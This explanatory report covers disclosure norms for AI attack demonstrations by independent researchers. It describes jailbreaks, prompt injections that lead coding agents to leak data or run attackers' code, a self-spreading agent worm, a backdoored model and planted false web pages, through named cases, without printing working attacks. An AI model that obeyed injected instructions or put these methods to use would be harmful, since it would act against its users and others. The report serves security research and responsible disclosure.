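# Norms for Publishing AI Attack Demonstrations by Amateurs and Independent Researchers

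## What is an AI attack demonstration, and what are the ways to publish one?

An AI attack demonstration publicly shows that someone can make an AI system act against the intent of its maker or user. For example, a chatbot might answer a question its maker wanted it to refuse, or an assistant might read a web page and do what the page's author wanted instead of what its user asked. Companies and university laboratories produce many such demonstrations, and so do independent researchers, who test AI systems as a hobby or for a living without the backing of a large company, university or government.

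Anyone who finds a flaw has to decide how much to disclose and whom to tell first. Software security researchers argued over both questions long before chatbots existed, and most of the vocabulary for disclosure comes from their field. It fits AI systems imperfectly, mainly because a flaw in a model is often harder to repair than a flaw in a program.

### Four kinds of demonstration

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. A harmless one might get a chatbot to recite a rude limerick that its maker trained it to refuse. When someone abuses a jailbreak, the victims are often people who never used the model. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who learns from a jailbroken model how to make a biological weapon and then uses the weapon on others. Some jailbreaks work only for one narrow request, while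 universal jailbreaks work across a wide range of harmful requests. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that testers have found universal jailbreaks even in the most advanced models.

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them against its user's wishes. In a harmless demonstration, a researcher might hide text on a web page that makes an assistant end its summary of the page with a pancake recipe. A real attack can harm the user. Zingg and colleagues, for example, describe a seller who hides text on a product page so that customers' shopping agents buy something more expensive. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology published by the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) use "prompt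 injection" more broadly, to include instructions that the user types in directly.

Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data, or in the documents it looks up when it answers, to change its behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues use the term only for training data. A researcher could post a few pages about an invented beetle and wait for a chatbot to describe the beetle as real. An attacker could instead plant text that creates a backdoor, meaning that the model behaves normally until a chosen phrase appears, which can harm anyone who later relies on the model. According to Zingg and colleagues, a few poisoned documents can be enough, although an outsider does not know whether or when a developer will collect them. A live poisoning demonstration is therefore hard to contain, because the researcher cannot choose which models pick up the planted material and has no easy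 way to remove it from them.

The software around a model also has ordinary bugs, which conventional exploits use. In April 2025, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that collects reports of software flaws, listed several in PyTorch Lightning, a toolkit for training models. Researchers traditionally demonstrate a serious bug harmlessly by making the target computer open its calculator. An attacker could use the same bug to harm whoever runs the software and the people whose data it holds.

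The kinds overlap. In February 2025, for example, CERT/CC recorded that a prompt injection could make PandasAI, a tool for asking questions about data in plain language, run an attacker's code. The label given to a flaw can determine whether a company looks at the finder's report at all. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, found that the policies were most likely to cover an AI flaw when they described it by the security rule it breaks.

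### How much to publish

The least a finder can publish is the claim that a flaw exists. This gives attackers little, but nobody can check the claim, and it can still have large effects. In June 2026, the US government cut off access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the decision to an alleged narrow jailbreak. Anthropic responded that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

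One step up is publishing a screenshot or transcript of the model's output. This is more persuasive, though readers still cannot repeat the test and have to trust that the finder did not invent or cherry-pick the result. The danger depends entirely on the content, since a rude limerick is harmless but everyone who sees a screenshot of weapon instructions then has those instructions. When Barton-Cooper privately reported a jailbreak to the AI company SpaceXAI in October 2025, he still blacked out parts of the model's answer about a chemical weapon.

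A finder can also describe in general terms what kind of input defeats the safeguards. This is useful to defenders because they can then look for a class of attacks, not only one example. In software, an attacker usually needs skill and time to turn such a description into a working exploit. Jailbreaks probably require less of both, because the finished attack is often ordinary writing.

The most complete way to publish an attack is to release the working artefact, meaning the exact prompt, the poisoned file or the attack code. Security researchers use the term "proof of concept" for a working example that shows a flaw can be exploited. Anyone can run the artefact, so it is both the best evidence and the most useful form of publication to an attacker. Some researchers insist on releasing it for scientific reasons. JailbreakBench, a public test of jailbreaks, requires open artefacts from those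 who submit results.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, reports results without releasing the attacks. A team at MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds tests for AI systems, put 264 harmful requests to eight models, first plainly and then rewritten with known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The team published the totals, a grade for each model and the broad categories of attack. It withheld the prompts, templates and code, partly to prevent misuse and partly because developers could train a model on published prompts to raise its score without making it more robust. It also withheld any breakdown of which model failed on which kind of harm, in part because it could not yet put proper margins of error on those figures.

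They treated every one of these choices as irreversible, since nobody can take back a published result. They also asked whether each item merely documented a weakness or materially reduced the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. What a piece of information lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools and sources already allow is usually called uplift. Anthropic used the word in the Fable dispute, when it dismissed some of the jailbreaks reported to it as minor findings without uplift specific to its model.

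### Whom to tell, and when

Under full disclosure, the finder publishes all the details without waiting for a fix. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* says the maker usually gets less than a day's warning, if any. Supporters argue that users deserve to know about flaws in what they use and that publicity forces companies to act. But until the flaw is fixed, anyone can use the published details to attack those users.

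Coordinated disclosure means telling the maker about a flaw first and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. An older name for it is "responsible disclosure", which CERT/CC dropped because it turned a practical question into a moral one. The embargo is the period in which the parties keep a reported flaw from the public. In software, 90 days is a common length, which came out of a long dispute between researchers and vendors. A longer embargo is not always safer, because attackers may find the flaw independently in the meantime, and a secret is more likely to leak when more parties know it. Both reasons come from CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with the National Security Agency and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain.

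In a confidential report, the finder tells the maker about a flaw and lets the maker decide whether to make it public. Many of these reports go through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws under set terms. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), a post from the disclosure project disclose.io, says most bounty programmes still work this way and warns that the details may never come out if the company ignores the report. Some companies also require a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that bars the finder from discussing the flaw. CISA and its partners advise against blanket non-disclosure agreements and against "silent fixes", where a company repairs a flaw without mentioning that it existed.

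The remaining option is withholding, where the finder tells neither the maker nor the public. Finders may withhold because they fear a lawsuit or an account ban, think the flaw is too dangerous to write down anywhere, or want to use or sell it. The flaw then stays unfixed, and the next person who finds it can exploit it.

The route a finder chooses is separate from how much detail they publish. They can wait for a fix and then release a full proof of concept, or publish a claim with no details on the day of discovery, without warning anyone. CERT/CC uses a separate term, "limited disclosure", for publishing some facts while withholding the proof of concept to slow attackers down until a fix is in place.

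### Why AI flaws are harder to repair

Coordinated disclosure depends on the maker being able to fix the flaw and get the fix to users. Makers of ordinary software can usually do both. As Zingg and colleagues point out, most patches change only a few lines of code, and app stores and automatic updates deliver them. Installing a patch protects the user who installs it, so users have a selfish reason to do it. This is true of the bugs in PyTorch Lightning, but much less so of flaws in a model's behaviour. The prospects for fixing those depend on where the model runs and who controls it.

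A hosted model runs on its maker's own servers, so the maker can change it for everyone at once. The quickest fix is to add a filter on its inputs or outputs without changing the model, which can take just days. People in the field disagree about how much this achieves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Google has said that such issues need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Testing of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 supports both views. According to the security firm Penligent, which summarised OpenAI's own safety documentation, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks, but the institute expected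 further testing to find similar ones. So a company can often stop a particular jailbreak quickly, which is worth doing, but the underlying weakness may well remain.

Changing the model itself takes longer. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads code to find a faulty line. Developers can train the model further, but Zingg and colleagues report that this is unreliable and sometimes only teaches the model to hide the problem. They think only retraining from scratch is sure to remove a particular flaw, and that is too expensive to do after each discovery. Even retraining would not guarantee safe answers, because a model produces new text every time it runs.

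The difference between AI and software is one of degree. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a comparison of AI testing with older security testing, notes that researchers have studied slightly altered pictures that fool image-recognition systems for more than a decade, with little progress toward a fix. But it adds that some long-lived software flaws can't be patched either. Security teams handle those by blocking known exploits, making attacks harder and layering several defences, and AI companies now do much the same.

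An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, so its maker cannot recall or repair every copy. The maker can publish a better version but cannot make anyone install it. Whoever runs the model can also leave out any filters, and Zingg and colleagues cite work showing that users can cheaply remove the safety training itself. The selfish reasons for patching ordinary software do not apply either, because someone who wants a jailbroken model will not install the update, and the honest users who do install it protect nobody else. The purpose of an embargo is therefore unclear. It might give firms that offer the model as a service time to add their own filters, or let the maker improve the next version, but existing copies would not change. The argument for withholding the working artefact, perhaps permanently, is strongest for flaws in open-weight models.

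One flaw may also affect several companies' models at once. In January 2025, CERT/CC published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), which treated a jailbreak much like a bug in one company's product. Three months later, it published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle had each reported a jailbreak that worked with almost the same wording on many services. The notice listed eight services for one jailbreak and seven for the other, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. CERT/CC told most of the companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published the notice on 25 April, so most companies had seven weeks' warning and X had 17 days. The notice reports that various companies had altered their services, but the only company statement it reproduces is from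 DeepSeek, which called the matter a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in its system's architecture.

A private message to one company would have left the others exposed. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) conclude in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that AI needs coordination centres that pass each report on to everyone it concerns. But each extra recipient adds to the risk of a leak, which CISA and its partners warn about.

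### What independent researchers lack

"Independent" often means only independent of the company under test. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, is independent in that sense, but it tests models for many developers before release and knows people who work there. A researcher who is independent in the narrower sense has neither the testing work nor the contacts, and the lack of contacts causes trouble first. Barton-Cooper sent his October 2025 report of a universal jailbreak to the address SpaceXAI gives for such reports and got only an automated reply. He and Gleave write that, in their experience, getting attention for a finding has required personally knowing people on the right team. Even FAR.AI has no guarantee that a company will act.

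Probing a model for harmful answers breaks most developers' terms of use, and a person without a lawyer has to guess the legal consequences. A safe harbour, meaning a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from legal action or account bans, would remove the guesswork. CISA and its partners offer companies a template clause for authorising such research and promising not to sue. But according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, companies often exclude jailbreaks from the security programmes that would carry such promises.

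Nobody reviews the ethics of a hobbyist's blog post before it goes up. Maple and colleagues showed their preliminary results and publication plan to outside experts, and changed the plan as a result. Child-safety experts told them that a model-by-model breakdown of failures involving child sexual exploitation would be valuable to organisations that respond to such abuse, even though it looks like something to keep secret. MLCommons now expects to publish one. A person working alone could easily publish too much or too little.

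The last gap is access. The UK AI Security Institute could attack GPT-5.6 before its public release, while OpenAI still had time to respond. An independent researcher normally gets access to a hosted model on launch day, like any other customer, so any flaw they find is already in a product that people are using. Open-weight models are the exception, because an amateur can examine the same files as a government laboratory, but the developer can't fix flaws in copies that are already in circulation.

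## How do amateurs and independent researchers publish now?

Independent researchers follow no common practice. Some post a jailbreak within a day or so of a model's launch, without first reporting it to the developer. Others report a flaw privately, wait months for an answer and publish when they run out of patience. A few describe what they found but never release the attack. The company's behavior seems to influence the choice at least as much as the severity of the flaw.

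### Posting at launch

Perhaps the best-known independent jailbreaker calls himself Pliny the Liberator. He usually announces his jailbreaks on the social network X soon after a model comes out. On 6 August 2025, for example, he announced that he had jailbroken GPT-OSS, a set of open-weight models that OpenAI had just released. He said he had got them to produce material on methamphetamine, Molotov cocktails, the nerve agent VX and malware.

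Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-OSS alongside a $500,000 challenge for people who found and reported new risks in the models. Pliny posted his findings publicly instead of submitting them. OpenAI had said that GPT-OSS did about as well as its earlier model o4-mini on standard tests of resistance to jailbreaks, so by posting he challenged the company's account of its safeguards.

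It is hard to say how much harm or good the post did, because a list of topics doesn't show whether the answers would have helped anyone make a weapon. A private report would have achieved less than usual, because people had already downloaded the models and OpenAI could not fix their copies.

Pliny did much the same with a hosted model in June 2026, when he claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed the claim. On 24 July 2026, he departed from his usual practice and withheld a jailbreak that he called universal. Withholding makes more sense for a universal jailbreak than for most others, because a single prompt would serve attackers with many different aims.

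### Reporting first and publishing anyway

Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher who writes the blog Embrace the Red, tells the company about a flaw before he publishes it. In August 2025 he ran a series called the Month of AI Bugs, mostly about coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs for a developer. Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, many with a video. They cover products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, GitHub and smaller companies, and four are about the coding tool Windsurf.

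Most of the attacks relied on prompt injection. They showed that a stranger's text could make an agent leak its user's private data or run the stranger's programs on the user's computer. In Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), Rehberger wrote that he had found flaws in every coding agent he reviewed and reported them to the makers. Many companies fixed the flaws quickly, some within days. Others ignored his reports for months, and a few stopped answering him. He thought some did not know what to do about prompt injection but kept adding risky features.

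Rehberger published his whole attack on Devin, a coding agent made by Cognition, because the company stopped responding to him. He had to pay $500 of his own money for 30 days of access. He then showed that text on a web page could lead Devin to give an outsider control of the machine it worked on, along with any passwords stored there. He told Cognition on 6 April 2025, and it acknowledged the report a few days later. In Embrace the Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, he writes that the company then left his questions about a fix and joint publication unanswered for more than 120 days. He included the recommendations he had sent to Cognition in April and advice for users, such as keeping sensitive data away from Devin.

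Devin was not the only case. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) reviewed the first half of the series and found that in "an alarming number of cases" the company had not fixed the flaw within 90 or 120 days. He thought most of these flaws remained because fixing them would have made the product much less useful. For example, an agent that never reads text from strangers is safe from their instructions, but it can't help much with code other people wrote.

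If Willison is right, the usual reasoning behind an embargo no longer applies. A deadline gives a company time to repair a flaw and a reason to hurry. When the flaw is part of the design, a longer wait gains little, but publication probably won't produce a repair either. Publication can still let customers decide whether to use the product at all, and under what restrictions.

Waiting to publish is also risky, because an attacker could find the same flaw in the meantime. Willison notes that another researcher, Elad Beber, had independently reported one of the flaws in the series, in a tool that gives Anthropic's models access to files.

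Rehberger was more careful with the last post in the series. For *AgentHopper* he built a program that could spread by itself from one developer's coding agent to another's. It relied on flaws in four products, and he published it only after the makers had patched them all. He also added a switch that required his approval before the program entered each new code repository. According to Embrace the Red's *AgentHopper*, the program was "scary simple" to write. The extra caution seems right, because a self-spreading program could reach people its author never meant to attack, whereas someone who exploits the Devin flaw has to lure each victim.

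Mindgard, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, waited even longer before publishing. On 15 December 2025 it found that opening a folder of someone else's code in Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, could run a program hidden in the folder without any warning. This was an ordinary software bug and didn't involve tricking the model. Mindgard demonstrated it by opening the calculator app, as is traditional, and reported it to Cursor the same day.

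Mindgard's report to Cursor shows how a report can get lost. Nobody confirmed receiving the email. In January, Mindgard asked publicly on LinkedIn for a contact, and Cursor's head of security replied that an automated step had failed. He invited Mindgard to resubmit the report through the company's private bug bounty on HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports. The report was closed as out of scope. Mindgard objected, and HackerOne reopened the case, reproduced the bug and passed the details on. Mindgard asked for updates in February, March and April but received no substantive reply. On 1 June it told HackerOne that it intended to publish, and on 14 July it released full details, with advice on how users could protect themselves. By Mindgard's count, Cursor had released more than 197 new versions in the meantime without fixing the bug.

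Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* (2026) calls its own publication full disclosure, "the nuclear option". The term partly fits, because Mindgard published everything before a fix existed. But Cursor had seven months' notice, so the case looks more like an attempt at coordinated disclosure in which the company did not cooperate.

Going public quickly got Mindgard what months of private messages had not, a clear statement of Cursor's position. Cursor told the news site Dark Reading that it did not consider the bug a security issue, because customers are responsible for checking the code they open. It conceded that it should have told Mindgard this directly. Mindgard replied in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* (2026) that makers of similar developer tools had treated the same kind of bug as theirs to fix, and that the setting Cursor recommended as protection was off by default.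 When Mindgard wrote its reply, Cursor had still neither fixed the bug nor promised to.

### Waiting for the fix

Coordinated disclosure can also go quickly. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini of the security company Hacktron, who published under their handles, took over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts on 25 July 2026. They combined a bug in the software that runs OpenAI's public help forum with a flaw in the company's sign-in system. Because the employees had connected their accounts to other services, the researchers could also reach OpenAI's internal code. To prove this without reading anything sensitive, they used one employee's account to propose a harmless change to the code, then stopped testing.

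The researchers had reported the first findings that morning through OpenAI's bug bounty, and they added the proof in the afternoon. They also messaged friends at OpenAI on X to make sure someone saw it. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first report. The researchers told Discourse, the maker of the forum software, on the same day. Discourse replied on Sunday, had a fix by Monday and published a security notice on Tuesday.

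The Hacktron team published its own account on 13 September, 50 days after the discovery. The long, technical account explains how the team found both flaws. At OpenAI's request, the team left out the link to the proposed code change. OpenAI had paid the team $6,500 on 1 September and said the award covered only the flaw on its own side, because its bounty terms excluded testing of the forum.

Barton-Cooper's report to SpaceXAI drew only an automated reply. The Hacktron team, by contrast, had an undeniable result, a type of flaw that every security department recognises, and friends inside the company. A hobbyist with a jailbreak usually has none of these advantages, though it is hard to know which mattered most in Hacktron's case.

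Even here, the fix did not reach everyone who needed it. People who run their own copy of Discourse have to update it themselves, and the researchers warned them in their post. The bug was in a small library for reading image files, and the team has since traced that library to Slack, Meta, GitHub's business product and several tools for building websites. The library's maintainers had changed the faulty code a year earlier but had not documented the change as a security fix, which may be why the version on OpenAI's forum still lacked it. CISA and its partners advise against silent fixes for reasons like this.

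The team found the bug with the help of Claude Opus 4.8, which it asked to inspect the library for security problems. The team went from first discovery to OpenAI's internal code in under 72 hours. If a publicly available model can do much of this work, other people with the same model can probably find the same bugs, and a long embargo gives less protection than it used to. Rehberger drew a similar conclusion on the website for his series, Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), where he called on companies to assess and fix flaws faster now that attackers have AI too.

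### Planting false information

Poisoning demonstrations raise a further problem because showing that the attack works in the real world may require the researcher to put something false where strangers will find it.

PoisonGPT is the standard early example. In 2023 the company Mithril Security altered GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon but otherwise behaved normally. Mithril edited the finished model rather than its training data, so this was not strictly data poisoning. The company then uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, under a name one letter away from EleutherAI, the group that made the original.

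The page warned visitors that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it did not mention that the model would give false information. Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) reports that people downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it for breaking the site's rules. Mithril had been in touch with Hugging Face beforehand but had not mentioned the upload. Its chief executive, Daniel Huynh, said that the people who downloaded the model almost certainly knew what it was, and that a false answer about the moon landing could do little damage. He conceded that more coordination would have been useful, though mainly "to properly market our findings".

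*PoisonGPT* was partly marketing. Huynh and Hardouin published the code for altering the model, argued that nobody could currently verify where a model came from, and invited readers to join the waiting list for a Mithril product that would solve this. A Hugging Face spokeswoman agreed about the underlying problem but described their framing as an advertisement. They also reported that the altered model scored within 0.1% of the original on a standard benchmark, and concluded that such tests would miss the change. This was weaker evidence than it looked, because the benchmark tests for toxic language and there was little reason to expect it to catch an error about the moon.

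Mithril could have made its technical point without deceiving anyone. It offered the same model under its own name after the takedown, and could have done so from the start. The impersonation showed only that people might mistype a name or fail to check it, and Huynh and Hardouin themselves listed impersonation as an optional step.

In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain gave a much simpler demonstration. He published a page on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by hot-dog-eating skill, cited a South Dakota contest that never took place, and put himself first. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the ranking as fact. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* puts the effort at about 20 minutes. Germain works for a large broadcaster, so he is not strictly an independent researcher, but he used only what an amateur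 would have.

The BBC journalist took some care over whom his joke might affect. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says the other names on the list were invented or belonged to real reporters who had given permission. He thought calling himself the best technology reporter might be unethical, so he looked for a sillier claim. When he contacted the companies, they told him they already knew about the problem and were working on it.

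The demonstration probably gave attackers little help. Germain got the idea from Lily Ray, a search-engine specialist, who told him the practice was already widespread. He also found companies using it to promote medical products and financial services. Germain added publicity and a harmless example that anyone could understand.

But the false claim was hard to get rid of. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take the title from Germain with a page about a later contest, but the chatbot she tested kept naming him as champion. He thinks this was partly because his own BBC article had repeated the claim, even though the article said it was untrue. Another claim he invented, about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping, still appeared in Google's AI summaries when the interviewer searched for it. Anyone who runs a live demonstration of this kind should therefore choose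 a falsehood that can safely stay online permanently.

### The rules people write for themselves

Some independent researchers, lacking an employer or ethics board, have written their own codes of conduct. The most common rule is to publish the class of flaw but not the method.

Failure-First, a research project on how AI systems break, has a written policy of this type. Its members promise to publish structural patterns but store working exploits, specific prompts and step-by-step instructions in a private repository. If they find a flaw in a particular product, they notify its maker before disclosing it publicly. They also promise to keep their methods, datasets and tools open so that others can verify the work. This openness is in tension with withholding exploits, because a dataset that lets a reader repeat a test of a safeguard may contain much of what an attacker needs.

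In *The Responsible Disclosure Problem in AI Safety Research*, Laborde sorts his findings from two years of jailbreaking models into three tiers. He publishes failures that are obvious and harmless, such as a model that starts screaming nonsense. For more serious flaws, he describes the type of failure but leaves out the method and censors heavily. In the third tier, he acknowledges that the model gives answers that would be both harmful and convincing, but doesn't show them. His main example is a model that persuades a vulnerable person of the soothing effects of self-harm.

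Laborde says the drawback is that his best evidence is in the tier that nobody may see. He once presented his work at a multinational company, and after his redactions the talk barely made sense. He could keep only the parts about computer security, because that field has accepted rules for discussing attacks. He would like a trusted intermediary to receive dangerous findings and pass them to people able to act. He also points out that Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its formal disclosure programme but accepts them at a separate email address, with no timetable or promise of legal protection.

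Laborde's frustration is understandable, but his readers have to take his word that the worst findings are real and as bad as he says. If he tells nobody about a finding, the model also stays unchanged. Failure-First avoids the second problem by notifying the model's maker, provided the maker reads its messages.

Both codes depend on a distinction between a class of flaw and a method, which is blurry for jailbreaks because getting from one to the other takes so little work. Under both codes, the person who made the discovery also decides whether it counts as a class of flaw or a method.

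Other rules concern how people test. These may be easier to keep, because researchers only have to limit what their own test can do, without guessing how a reader might use a published detail. The Hacktron team stopped once it had proved its access. Rehberger made his virus ask permission before each step, and Germain got consent from the people he named.

### What researchers get out of it

Money motivates this work less than one might expect. The Hacktron team received $6,500 for a route into OpenAI's internal code, a modest sum for three specialists. Rehberger paid for his access to Devin and says he spent many evenings and weekends on his series. Pliny passed over a challenge worth $500,000, although he may have thought he was unlikely to win.

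A public post brings credit, which a confidential report often does not, and for a small firm that credit is also advertising. Hacktron, Mindgard and Mithril all sell something related to the problem they publicised, and each published its account on a company site that promotes its products. This gives the firms a reason to choose dramatic targets and to describe their findings in dramatic terms. It doesn't make the findings wrong, and HackerOne reproduced Mindgard's.

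Principle and frustration are harder to separate as motives for publishing. Rehberger's motto is "learn the hacks, stop the attacks", and he says he wants more people to test AI systems and hold their makers to account. Researchers seem most likely to lose patience when a company stops replying. Mindgard says it prefers coordinated disclosure and turned to full disclosure only because Cursor had stopped responding.

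Social media gives researchers another reason to publish quickly. A jailbreak is news mainly while the model is new. Dataconomy wrote about Pliny's GPT-OSS post a day after he posted it, and probably no one would have covered the same jailbreak 90 days later. Several people may also be attacking the same model, and only the first to post gets the credit. The bug bounty programme 0DIN complained about this after the launch of Fable 5. Its *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* (2026) contrasts the attention given to a single viral post with the programme's own collection of working jailbreaks. 0DIN also promotes a scanner for such attacks, so it had its own interest in publicity.

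Researchers can also get attention without publishing quickly. Rehberger reported the flaws he found over several months, then published them as a series, almost one a day. Willison called the result "fantastic and horrifying". The Hacktron post was still striking after seven weeks, because a break-in at OpenAI stays interesting longer than a jailbreak does. The pressure to publish immediately is greatest for jailbreaks, which are also the flaws developers most need to hear about before everyone else does.

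### The argument over open posting

People who publish unfixed flaws mostly argue that doing so serves users. Rehberger writes that users can protect themselves and make informed decisions only if they know about a risk. Mindgard argues that once a company stops communicating, a researcher who stays quiet leaves its customers with a false sense of safety. Both also hope that embarrassment will work where private messages have failed, and Rehberger says on his website that he draws attention to unresponsive companies to encourage them to act.

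They also argue that developers of different agents keep making the same mistakes, and that a detailed post lets them check their own products. After only two weeks of the series, for example, Willison had picked out several patterns that recurred across companies. Rehberger adds that public demonstrations help people see through advertising for systems that nobody yet knows how to make secure.

These are good reasons for what Rehberger and Mindgard did, but they support launch-day jailbreaks less well. A Devin customer who reads about the flaw can keep passwords away from the tool, and a Cursor user can open unfamiliar code on an isolated machine. People whom someone might hurt with a jailbroken chatbot's help cannot use the news to protect themselves. Rehberger and Mindgard had also given the companies months to respond, and much of their case rests on the companies' failure to do so. Someone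 who posts within a day of a launch cannot say the developer ignored them. The argument about advertising applies best to launch-day jailbreaks, since a company's claims about its safeguards get the most attention at launch. The argument for speed is also stronger for open-weight models, because the maker cannot fix the copies people already have.

Shayne Longpre, an MIT doctoral student who led a proposal for better reporting of AI flaws, calls the current situation "a little bit of the Wild West" in MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. He says jailbreakers who share their methods on X put models and users at risk. He is just as critical of researchers who tell only one company about a jailbreak that may work on many.

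Researchers who believe in openness must also decide how much detail to give. Rehberger could have told Devin's users to keep their secrets away from it without publishing every step of the attack. Cognition could then have dismissed the warning more easily, and other developers would have learned less from it, but attackers would have had more work to do. Mindgard had less choice, because its advice to administrators specifies exactly what to block, and anyone who reads it can work out the attack.

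Longpre's last complaint is that some researchers keep flaws secret because they fear an account ban or prosecution for breaking a company's terms of use. Nobody can count such cases, since these researchers do not talk about them. Laborde also withholds findings, and although he does so to avoid hurting readers, the developers still do not learn about them.

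## What disclosure rules did software security settle on?

Software security settled on coordinated disclosure with a deadline, after which the finder publishes whether or not a fix exists. The deadline is mostly custom and took more than a decade of argument to establish. In 2026, AI tools began finding flaws much faster than people could fix them, which reopened the argument about how long to wait.

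### How the deadline came about

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-spreading program written by a student, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. The US defence research agency DARPA responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), where people could report security problems they found. In its first decade CERT/CC passed reports to software makers and usually published nothing until a fix was ready. This kept the details from attackers, but a maker could leave a flaw unfixed for years without its customers hearing about it.

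People who disliked this set up their own mailing lists. Bugtraq, which Scott Chasin started in 1993, carried full descriptions of flaws, often with working exploit code. Full Disclosure, which had very little moderation, followed in 2002. Supporters of these lists argued that attackers traded flaws among themselves anyway, so secrecy mainly kept defenders ignorant. They also found that companies that had ignored private emails responded quickly to public posts.

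Software companies thought the lists were arming criminals. In October 2001, after a year of damaging worms, Scott Culp of Microsoft's security response centre published an essay calling the publication of exploits "information anarchy". He argued that the people who wrote the worms had learned from published exploits, and that an administrator can install a patch without knowing how to attack the flaw it fixes. The second point is true once a patch exists, but it doesn't address the complaint that many companies wrote patches only under public pressure.

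By then two compromises already existed. In 2000 a researcher calling himself Rain Forest Puppy wrote RFPolicy, which let the finder of a flaw publish it if the maker didn't reply to a report within five working days. If the maker did reply, the finder was supposed to help reproduce the flaw and to hold off publishing while the maker had good reasons for delay. RFPolicy also asked makers to credit the finder. That October, CERT/CC began publishing flaws by default 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch. Makers could still ask for more time, but they could no longer prevent publication by doing nothing.

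The 90-day deadline comes mostly from Project Zero, a team Google set up in 2014 to look for flaws in its own and other companies' software. The team applied the deadline strictly. In January 2015, it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled fix, and Microsoft complained publicly that customers would suffer because Google had held to its deadline. The next month, Google added a 14-day grace period for companies with a fix nearly ready. In 2021, it began waiting another 30 days after a timely patch before publishing technical details, so that people had time to install the patch.

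According to Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), Project Zero kept its "90+30" rule but now announces, within a week of each report, which maker received it, which product it concerns and when the deadline expires. Other companies that build on the product can then prepare for a fix. Attackers also learn where to look, although a product's name alone doesn't narrow the search much.

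Two international standards describe how software makers should handle flaws. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports from outsiders and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers checking, ranking and repairing flaws inside the company. Neither sets a deadline in days. Someone who reports a flaw with a 90-day deadline is therefore relying on custom and on a threat to publish, which is less credible from an amateur than from Google.

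### One report, day by day

Suppose a hobbyist finds that a photo-sorting program runs a stranger's code when it opens a damaged picture. She decides to follow Project Zero's timing. If all goes reasonably well, the case might run like this:

- Day 0: She writes to the security address on the company's website. Her report names the affected version, explains how to reproduce the bug and what an attacker could do with it, and gives day 90 as her deadline.
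- Day 3: The company acknowledges the report and gives her a case number and a contact.
- Day 12: An engineer reproduces the bug and rates it as serious. The company reserves a CVE number, a public identifier that lets everyone refer to the same flaw by the same name.
- Day 55: The company sends her a trial fix. She finds that a slightly different picture still gets through, and the engineers try again.
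- Day 70: The company releases the patch with an advisory, a short notice that lists the affected versions, tells users what to do and credits her by name.
- Day 100: She publishes her full account, including the proof of concept, 30 days after the patch.

Under CERT/CC's default, the public would have learned of this flaw on day 45, almost four weeks before the patch. If she had only reported it confidentially, the public might never have found out. If the company had missed the 90-day deadline, she would have published anyway, perhaps with advice on avoiding damaged pictures, or waited two more weeks if the fix was nearly done.

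Day 55 shows why companies want finders to stay involved, since a first fix often fails and the person who found the bug is well placed to notice. The credit on day 70 matters because, for an unpaid researcher, it is often the only reward and the main evidence of skill to show an employer.

### When the maker is silent, or the attacks have started

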